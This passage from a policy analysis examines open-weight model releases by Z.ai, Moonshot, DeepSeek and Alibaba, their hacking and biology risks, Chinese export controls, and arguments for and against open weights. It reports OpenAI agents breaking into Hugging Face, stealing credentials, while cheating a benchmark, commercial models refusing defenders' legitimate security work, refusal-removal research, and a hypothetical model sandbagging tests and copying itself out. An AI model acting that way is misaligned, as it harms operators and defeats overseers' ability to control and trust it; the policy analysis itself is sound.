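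Both models share a base model, so the whole gain came from post-training, the training done after pretraining. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June had the starting point from which Z.ai more than tripled this score. Few attackers could repeat Z.ai's training, which needed more practice environments than its staff could build by hand, but a state might be able to. Tests of GLM-5.2 as released could not have shown that additional training would raise the score this much.

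Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a tool for defenders. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote on X. It launched a site disclosing that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. In the same X post, it acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the weights after release.

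A two-week delay gives defenders a little more time, adding just over a tenth to a four-month lag. It would have achieved more if the tests had led Z.ai to change the model, but the model card mentions no findings from the security partners and no safeguard added in response. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws, and this restriction has no end date.

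Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, while the main model was still on hold. Flash has 320 billion parameters, compared with 753 billion for the main model. Z.ai's model card gives hacking scores only for the larger model. If Flash is nearly as good at hacking, the delay did little to keep that capability from the public.

After the two weeks, Z.ai also published the main model's weights. Hugging Face's page for the model has since shown about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 quantizations (compressed copies that need less memory), and Z.ai cannot recall those copies.

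### Moonshot

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. On 23 July AISI and CAISI reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from carrying out offensive hacking tasks. Moonshot published the weights four days later, according to Forkast.

Kimi K3's licence did little to limit misuse. According to TechInformed, some companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and products above a certain number of users or level of revenue must carry its branding. These terms are commercial and do not apply to private, internal use.

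Moonshot tried to limit the danger of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before release. It launched the model on its own services on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the environments where the model practised tasks, but kept general coding skills. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

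Moonshot measured the effect of its cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills by comparing the model with a similar version trained without the cuts. It used its own test, which involved exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
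| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. This put it below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model that it would otherwise have beaten. On this test, the cuts kept the release from adding to the hacking ability that people could already download.

The effect of the cuts looks much smaller when K3.1 Pro is compared with Moonshot's previous model, K3. K3.1 Pro gained 47.7 points over K3 and would have gained 57.2 without the cuts, so they removed about a sixth of the improvement. The released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as K3.

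Moonshot's aim is also less demanding than it sounds. The company says K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models. If those models define the absolute frontier, an open-weight model could become far more dangerous without extending that frontier. A promise not to exceed the best *open* model would be stricter.

On its Kimi site, Moonshot calls K3.1 Pro a post-trained version of Kimi K3. Filtering the new training data cannot by itself erase what K3 already learned in pretraining, so the protection is probably weaker than in models whose developers filtered the data from the start. An attacker could also use public material on hacking to train the missing skill back in. The main obstacle would be the cost of retraining a model with about three trillion parameters, which an attacker could avoid by downloading V4.1-Flash instead.

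Z.ai and Moonshot responded to the same danger in nearly opposite ways. Z.ai trained its model to be good at finding software flaws, then delayed releasing the weights. Moonshot limited that ability in its model and released the weights 12 days after launch, similar to the 11 days it took with Kimi K3. Moonshot's method has a lasting advantage because every downloaded copy starts out with the reduced ability, but it also gives defenders a weaker tool for checking their own software.

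Moonshot does not appear to have done anything comparable for biology. The accounts in AsiaOne and by Constantin describe cuts only to hacking material. K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, which scored about twice the experts' average on SecureBio's pathogen test. Unless Moonshot suppressed Kimi K3's knowledge of pathogens in later training, K3.1 Pro probably retains it.

### DeepSeek and Alibaba

Most of the public evidence on dangerous abilities in DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models comes from other organisations, such as AISI and Reflection AI. In Moonshot's comparison, V4.1-Flash scored higher than K3.1 Pro on the hacking test, which suggests that it deserves at least as much scrutiny.

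Alibaba released the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max, but Bloomberg reported that it launched its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, in mid-November 2026 without releasing them. Keeping the weights closed lets Alibaba use system-level safeguards, whether or not that was the reason.

Safety is one possible explanation for the decision. Revenue is another, because companies can charge more easily for a model that competitors cannot host, and Alibaba has a large cloud business. Government pressure is a third. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities had talked with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The timing is consistent with government pressure but does not show that those talks led to the decision.

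### American and European developers

Practice outside China is also uneven. OpenAI, Reflection AI and Meta published tests of dangerous abilities in their open-weight models. Amazon, which released Ergo, employs most of the researchers who proposed the criteria for material uplift.

In May 2024, Amazon, the French developer Mistral and Zhipu AI, as Z.ai was then called, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Two years later, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without such a framework.

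Mistral also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. The code's safety chapter asks developers of the most capable models to assess CBRN and hacking risks. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with EU law. Chinese developers that sign neither document can still offer their weights for download in Europe.

### The Chinese government backs openness and considers limits

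President Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Kimi K3's launch. He told the audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but also warned about how fast AI was advancing, The Wire China reported.

State bodies promoted the new models. The Beijing city government described K3 as the world's largest open-source model in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Two days after Moonshot published the weights, the state news agency Xinhua presented such models as affordable tools for poorer countries. Its article, republished by Guangming Online as *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), cites Hugging Face data showing that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the previous year. If the government values this reach, it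 has a strong reason not to restrict the models.

Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, nevertheless thought China might follow the United States in finding the most capable models "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form" (quoted in Shen, 2026, *South China Morning Post*, 8 July). He named biosecurity and hacking among the risks. Reuters' report of the July talks is better evidence that officials were considering limits, because Witzke was making a forecast.

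China's commerce and science ministries made the first formal proposal on 16 October. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The ministries took public comments until 15 November. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and would require a licence to export technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities.

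The commerce ministry's spokesperson explained the reasons for the AI controls in an interview published by ifeng, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The spokesperson said malicious-code technology could help attackers damage critical infrastructure, defence industry or government systems, and that the ministry worried about non-state groups obtaining it. Closed developers have a similar concern about misuse. The ministry did not mention biological weapons among its reasons.

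The draft is much less strict about open releases. Technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers would be exempt. New open-source releases of AI technology would get automatic licences, which the spokesperson said would be granted almost as soon as a company applied. The controls also wouldn't cover use through an app, a website or an API (the interface that lets other software call a hosted model).

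Under the draft, a Chinese company that installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's computers would ordinarily need a licence with a real review. If it published the same weights for everyone, it would get the licence automatically. That is odd if the main concern is misuse. Closed developers consider open release riskier, because they can still monitor and cut off a single customer. The draft makes more sense as a way to control valuable technology while protecting China's open-source industry, with misuse as a narrower concern.

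The size limit would restrict models with more than two trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, is above that limit and GLM-5.3 is far below it, even though GLM-5.3 scored higher on hacking in Z.ai's tests (54.4% against 32.2% on ExploitBench). A model like GLM-5.3 might instead fall under the entry on vulnerability discovery.

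The proposed ban on malicious-code technology could matter more, because a company cannot get an automatic licence for a banned export. Its effect would depend on how broadly officials apply it. If it covered only tools built to produce malware, it would not affect models like GLM-5.3. But any strong coding model can write some malware, so a broad reading would stop most of the releases that the government says it wants to encourage.

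From 16 October, companies had to register before exporting any listed technology, even though the rules were not yet final. On 22 October, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately replied to requests for comment, according to a report republished as *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). The account also reassured the industry that companies could continue their commercial work "as usual", Stan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*.

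For registration, the ministries ask who is exporting the technology, who will receive it and in which country, what it is for, and how much the deal is worth. Registration does not include a safety test. The questions suit a sale to a known customer, but a developer releasing open weights cannot know who will receive them or how they will be used. The registrations could still help Beijing later, because they show which companies are releasing what, and the ministries say they will keep adjusting the list.

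### Why hacking came first

The October proposals treat biology separately from AI. The draft would ban exports of certain technologies involving disease-causing microorganisms, which the ministries list under biomedicine. It does not cite dangerous biological knowledge in general AI models as a reason for controlling AI. Chinese authorities know about that danger. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2025, lists the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a risk of AI. So far, the visible restrictions on models have addressed other concerns.

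Events partly explain why hacking has drawn more attention than biology. Anthropic's Mythos Preview drew attention to hacking in April 2026, worried Beijing and led Chinese companies to try to build their own versions, according to AsiaOne. No comparable event has occurred in biology, where the strongest evidence still comes from written tests and one laboratory trial that found no clear benefit from AI.

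Hacking ability is also much easier for a developer to measure than biological misuse. Z.ai could run CyberGym, ExploitGym and ExploitBench itself and see that GLM-5.3 had improved sharply. Its model card lists no test of biological misuse, and several of the best such tests are not public. A developer is unlikely to notice a jump in an ability it never measures, so Z.ai's silence about biology is not evidence that its models are safe in that area.

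Commercial incentives also differ between cyber and biological capabilities. Customers value a model that finds software flaws, and Z.ai could advertise the flaws it had found while explaining the delay. Few customers would pay for detailed knowledge of how to make dangerous pathogens, so removing it should lose the developer less revenue, provided the developer can separate it from ordinary medicine and biology.

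The same methods would apply to biology. Z.ai could give biosecurity specialists early access during a delay, as it did with security companies, and Moonshot could filter the most dangerous pathogen material from its next pretraining run. Filtering would be more useful than a two-week delay, because defences against a virus take much longer to prepare.

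## What do defenders of open release argue, and what do critics reply?

Z.ai and Moonshot took some precautions, but both still published the weights of models that are good at hacking. Much of the public argument for such releases comes from American companies. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published on 24 July, eight days after Kimi K3's launch, urged the US government not to restrict open models too early. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by early August, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them on release, but think openness is worth those risks, partly because defenders need capable models too.

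### Hugging Face and the argument from defence

Supporters of open models could cite the break-in at Hugging Face earlier that month as an example. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) identifies the attackers as two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI called "even more capable". The models were trying to cheat on a benchmark, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

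Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset got the company's processing software to run the attacker's code. The AI agents then stole credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Monitoring software built on a language model detected the attack, and the security team had to reconstruct what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. After commercial models refused to help, the team ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, without sending attacker data or stolen credentials outside the company.

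Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thinks other defenders will need the same freedom. "Attackers are already using agents, and they obviously don't respect any guardrails," he said in an interview for *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). He argues that open models are the fastest way to give defenders, especially those outside the biggest companies, equal capabilities. He also says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

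Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated. According to The Next Web, he replied that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" and that attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can update its defenses.

An invented example shows where they disagree. Suppose attackers need four weeks to turn a published fix into an attack and a hospital needs twelve weeks to install it, so the hospital is exposed for eight weeks. If AI makes both sides four times as fast, the exposure falls to two weeks. But if the hospital's delay comes from scheduling downtime and checking medical equipment, AI may not shorten it. The attackers then need one week, the hospital still needs twelve, and the exposure rises to eleven. Delangue's argument works for organisations that can act as quickly as Hugging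 Face did, but Papadatos is probably right about many of the others.

The incident supports a narrower claim than Delangue's. GLM-5.2 reconstructed the attack after other software had detected it, and Hugging Face's staff closed the hole and rebuilt the affected machines. This is good evidence that defenders benefit from a capable model that they can run themselves and that won't refuse their requests, but it doesn't show how many attacks the same model might enable. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", but David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, used the case to argue for loosening American models' guardrails.

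*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also describes Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refusing its team's security requests. Closed developers can partly fix this by vetting defenders in advance. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, advises companies to apply for a programme that covers incident response and malware analysis before they need it. Advance vetting would have dealt with the refusals at Hugging Face, but the log and the credentials in it would still have gone to another company's servers. It also wouldn't help a small firm that had never heard of the programme.

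Another argument against alarm was that few attackers could afford to run the most capable models. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, made it in April 2026 in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, a response to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. He guessed that a model of that class might have eight trillion parameters and need about 100 high-end chips, at roughly $10,000 a day, though he warned readers not to rely on his numbers. At that price, he argued, an open equivalent would make the best attackers stronger without giving every teenager the same capability. Four months later Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, which has less than a tenth of that estimate's parameters and, in Epoch AI's tests, built working browser attacks for about $1,000 each. Cost still limits attackers, but much less than Lambert expected.

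### Does the argument carry over to biology?

Attack and defence have less in common in biology than in hacking, where the skill that finds a flaw also helps to fix it. A model that helps someone make a virus does not thereby produce a vaccine. In his reply to the open letter, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that capable models may be able to weaponise pandemic-level viruses quickly from widely available materials, whereas defence takes years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines. He presented the imbalance as something to test before release, and objected to the letter's signatories taking the opposite for granted.

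Some supporters of open source share the worry. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, strongly favours openness by default and credits it with progress in understanding how models work. But its author expects attack to outpace defence in the long run because, even if people manage to protect infrastructure, human bodies will stay about as vulnerable as they are now.

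Hugging Face's complaint also applies to biology, where closed models refuse legitimate questions, but vetting should work better for biologists than for software defenders. Most people who would build defences against a new pathogen work for vaccine developers, public health laboratories and DNA suppliers, which are few enough for a closed developer to check, whereas software defenders include every business with a website. A vaccine researcher can also usually wait a week for approval, but a company under attack can't. The defence argument is therefore considerably weaker in biology, the field in which closed developers first flagged their models.

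A different argument for tolerating open models in biology, made by the blogger Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, is that society would get a warning. He writes that most bioterrorists are incompetent, and that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of non-state attacks is zero. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, he argues, so an anthrax mailing that would have killed one person might kill two. Governments would then panic and ban open models. He concludes that people worried about AI should state their predictions honestly but save their political capital for dangers that come without warning, above all a takeover by a superintelligent AI.

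Alexander considers the best objection to be that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the two stages. If one AI-assisted attempt occurs every two years on average and the interval lasts a year, the chance of no attempt, and so no warning, is about 61% (e^−0.5). But he thinks AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. If attempts became four times as frequent, the chance of no warning would fall to about 14% (e^−2). He also expects hacking to alarm governments even without an attempted attack.

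His plan also has a problem specific to open weights, because a ban after the first attack would stop new releases but leave earlier downloads in place. The plan would work only if that attack came while the best public model was still too weak to help anyone cause a much larger disaster.

### Who gains from the warnings?

Defenders of open release also distrust the people giving the warnings. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed developers stand to benefit if governments scrutinize their open rivals more closely. Sacks and others call this regulatory capture, meaning that safety rules could protect the largest companies from competition.

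Mozilla's technology chief, Krikorian (2026), writes in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but earn only about 4% of the money. He observes that the loudest safety arguments arrived around the time models became cheap, and attributes this to incentives, without alleging a conspiracy. He adds that a closed developer can revoke access only for its own customers, and that the attackers Amodei fears "were never customers".

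Neither point is fully convincing. Krikorian himself says Amodei warned Congress about open models in 2023, well before those models threatened Anthropic's business. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report also described misuse of Claude that could support bioweapons development, so some people seeking dangerous help are customers. Krikorian is more convincing when he notes that many developers of strong open models are outside the US government's reach.

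Defenders of open release also question the evidence behind the warnings. Lambert recalls similar alarms over GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, which both "came and went", but he considers today's hacking risk less hypothetical than the biological risk discussed around GPT-4. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that governments should restrict a general-purpose technology only on confident evidence of harm. By that standard, the 2025 flags only weakly support limits, because the companies raised them as a precaution. *Beyond the Binary* gives the usual reply that the absence of a catastrophe so far does not show that open models are safe, and that waiting for clear harm could have serious consequences.

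The flags are more credible than the lobbying because they hurt the companies' own business. The safeguards on Claude slow down paying biologists, whereas a company loses nothing by warning about someone else's model. A flag can also advertise how capable a model is, but that would not explain why Anthropic kept paying for the safeguards. Much of the evidence about open models also comes from organisations that sell no models, such as AISI, CAISI and SaferAI.

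Defenders of open release also have commercial interests. Delangue's business depends on open models, and Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run them. Some of the letter's other signatories are cloud companies that rent out computers for the same purpose.

OpenAI's position is unclear. In *The Defender's Window*, the August post, Brockman warned that the next open-weight release would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He was writing about GLM-5.3 and linked to its launch page. He did not call for limits on open models, but advised companies to seek vetted access and to fix their systems quickly with AI. Most of his examples were OpenAI products, though he noted that competitors had alternatives. In July, an OpenAI spokesperson had told Axios that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness" and that the company wanted a national framework, but did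 not explain how it would work. OpenAI later signed the open letter, but it is reportedly still lobbying against open weights, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*.

DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that warnings like Brockman's might overstate the threat, because Kimi K3 had never managed to run arbitrary code in the joint British and American tests. That was reasonable in August, but it relied on an older model. GLM-5.3's working browser attacks have since given Brockman's warning more support.

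Amodei was more explicit than OpenAI, writing on 27 July that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and said banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would protect American AI companies without stopping criminals. He asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs), and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

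Alexander found the statement ambiguous, since its praise covers only harmless open models at a time when the industry expects open models to become dangerous at hacking. This ambiguity matters for the testing proposal. If regulators tested an open model with its refusals removed and blocked it if it reached the flagged level, closed models with good classifiers could pass while equally capable open ones failed. This could keep the most capable models closed without banning open weights as a category. Amodei allows for another outcome because he thinks new training methods may make open models safer.

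### Power, and research outside the companies

Many defenders of openness worry more about who will control AI than about hackers. The AI Frontiers commentary warns of "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies have to rent essential technology from a few firms. Alexander, who is neutral on open weights, says they are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models made the worry more concrete. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, another DeepLearning.AI letter, argues that both the government and Anthropic had shown they could cut off others' use of frontier models; nobody can do that to a copy on the user's own computers.

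Open weights solve only part of this problem. The AI Frontiers commentary concedes that few companies may be able to afford to train frontier models, and even fewer to give them away. Krikorian thinks power is already moving from models to the software around them, which controls what an AI system can access and remember. A business could download Kimi K3 for free and still be locked into someone else's software. Open release also spreads power to actors that most people don't want to have it. A reply to Greenblatt's 2025 post on open weights gives the example of North Korea, which probably can't train a frontier model but might be able to retrain one for weapons work.

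Independent research is the other main benefit of open release. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Closed developers could meet some of this need by giving researchers more access to hosted models. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes several stages of access between an ordinary hosted model and downloadable weights. Thinking Machines, an American company, publishes open-weight models and sells hosted fine-tuning, so it has a commercial interest in both.

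| Type of access | What it allows | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored use through a service | Testing answers, finding software flaws | Retraining the model or looking inside it |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Retraining on the user's own data and by the user's own methods | Privacy from the provider, guaranteed access |
| Internal access for vetted researchers | Studying the model's internal workings | Access for anyone the provider turns down |
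| Downloaded weights | All of the above, without permission | Any way to monitor users or withdraw the model |

Thinking Machines says hosted fine-tuning offers most of the benefits of openness while letting the provider watch for misuse and revoke access. It also credits open weights with helping researchers discover how shallow refusals are. Researchers found, for example, that they could remove a model's refusals by changing a single direction in its internal activity, and that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Vetted internal access could support the same experiments, but only if the provider agreed to let outsiders show that its safeguards were weak.

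Experiments are also harder to repeat on a hosted model, because its safeguards can change within weeks, as GPT-5.5's did, while downloaded weights stay the same. It is less clear how often researchers need the *largest* open models, whose value to safety research is central to Greenblatt's argument.

### Greenblatt's cost-benefit argument

Ryan Greenblatt accepts most of what critics say about biology and still thinks open release is probably worth it. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, from June 2025, he considers open models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. His argument has four steps:

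1. Such models would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19.
2. Their ordinary benefits would not justify this. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and he doubts that open weights would add that much to the economy compared with a closed release.
3. Later AI systems pose a far greater danger. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other AI-related causes at perhaps 20% of humanity.
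4. Open models reduce that later danger by more than they cost. Outside researchers can retrain them, study their internals and use versions that don't refuse, and the public becomes more aware of what AI can do.

The fourth step looks easy on these numbers. Twenty percent of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, so open models would offset a year's 100,000 deaths if they cut the later death toll by one part in 16,000. If they were available for five years before the dangerous systems arrived, they would need to cut it by about one part in 3,300.

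But if open models instead increased the later danger by just one part in 16,000, they would add another 100,000 expected deaths. Greenblatt mentions one way this could happen, which is that open models help outside researchers make AI more capable in general. Whether the overall effect is good or bad therefore matters more than its exact size, and he gives little evidence about which it is. He says he won't fully justify this step because it depends on difficult estimates of how much the extra research and awareness are worth.

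Readers challenged several of Greenblatt's premises. One reader said that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's large R1 and V3 models, mostly using much smaller ones instead. If so, developers could publish small models, which are cheaper to filter for biology, and keep most of the research benefit. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain but expected researchers to use bigger models over time. This objection weakens his case the most, because without the research benefit the fourth step depends mainly on public awareness.

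Another reader noted that terrorists rarely choose the most destructive attack available. Greenblatt replied that his estimate requires only a small number of slightly competent attempts. Someone else thought his estimate of the added pandemic risk, just over 0.1 percentage points a year, was too low. On the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Vasco Grilo compared Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 deaths with the historical average for epidemics and pandemics, which have killed about 0.029% of the world's population a year since 1900. That is equivalent to 2.4 million people today, so Greenblatt's figure would be an increase of about 4%. Grilo did not know whether that was too high or too low. Greenblatt said formal models based on expert surveys existed but were unpublished, so outsiders could not check his number against them.

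In a more serious scenario, a model deliberately does badly on its developer's tests. The developer might publish it, believing it to be weak, and the model could then copy itself and spread beyond anyone's control. Open release would then be a cause of the takeover that Greenblatt hopes it will help prevent.

Greenblatt would not promote open releases at this level, which he calls "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, and he thinks a company acts aggressively if it decides on one by itself. But he advises people worried about AI takeover not to campaign against such releases, partly because open models are popular and the fight would take a lot of resources. He also rejects fighting early releases to set a precedent for later ones. One reader countered that some people should object in advance so that others will believe them after something goes wrong, and Greenblatt tentatively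 agreed.

He still opposes careless releases, and wants developers to test open models properly, filter virology out of the training data and lobby for better screening of DNA orders. He guesses that filtering might cut the risk by a factor of two or three.

### What would change their minds?

Greenblatt would probably turn against open releases once models could speed up algorithmic progress in AI by about half, copy themselves and survive without human help, or significantly accelerate research on biological weapons. He might favour even very capable open models if researchers had basically solved the problem of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. The speed-up in algorithmic progress looks closer than it did in 2025. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, notes that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with Claude Code and that the open-weight Kimi K3 designed a chip to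 run a small AI model, but neither example measures algorithmic progress.

Lambert acknowledged in April that hacking might become a red line for open releases. He thought governments might need to monitor and perhaps regulate specific abilities if open models were keeping up in cybersecurity and defenders fixed little during their months of private access to Mythos. AISI and Epoch AI have since answered the question of whether open models are keeping up, putting them roughly four to seven months behind. Lambert's position now depends mostly on how well defenders used their private access.

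Thinking Machines would publish a riskier model once society's defences had improved enough, but it has not said what evidence would show that they had. Amodei says pre-release tests should settle whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger. The AI Frontiers commentary would also accept compulsory outside evaluation before release, so there is more agreement about testing than is apparent from the public argument.

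Defenders and critics disagree about what to do when the tests are inconclusive. The AI Frontiers commentary would allow a release unless there is confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. *Beyond the Binary* would allow it only with credible evidence that developers and governments can control the risk. For an open model as good at biology as a flagged closed one, only the first rule currently permits release. A large laboratory trial of such a model, with its refusals removed, could narrow the disagreement. A clear increase in novices' success would provide the evidence that the commentary requires, while a well-run trial that found almost no increase would remove much of the reason for keeping the model closed.
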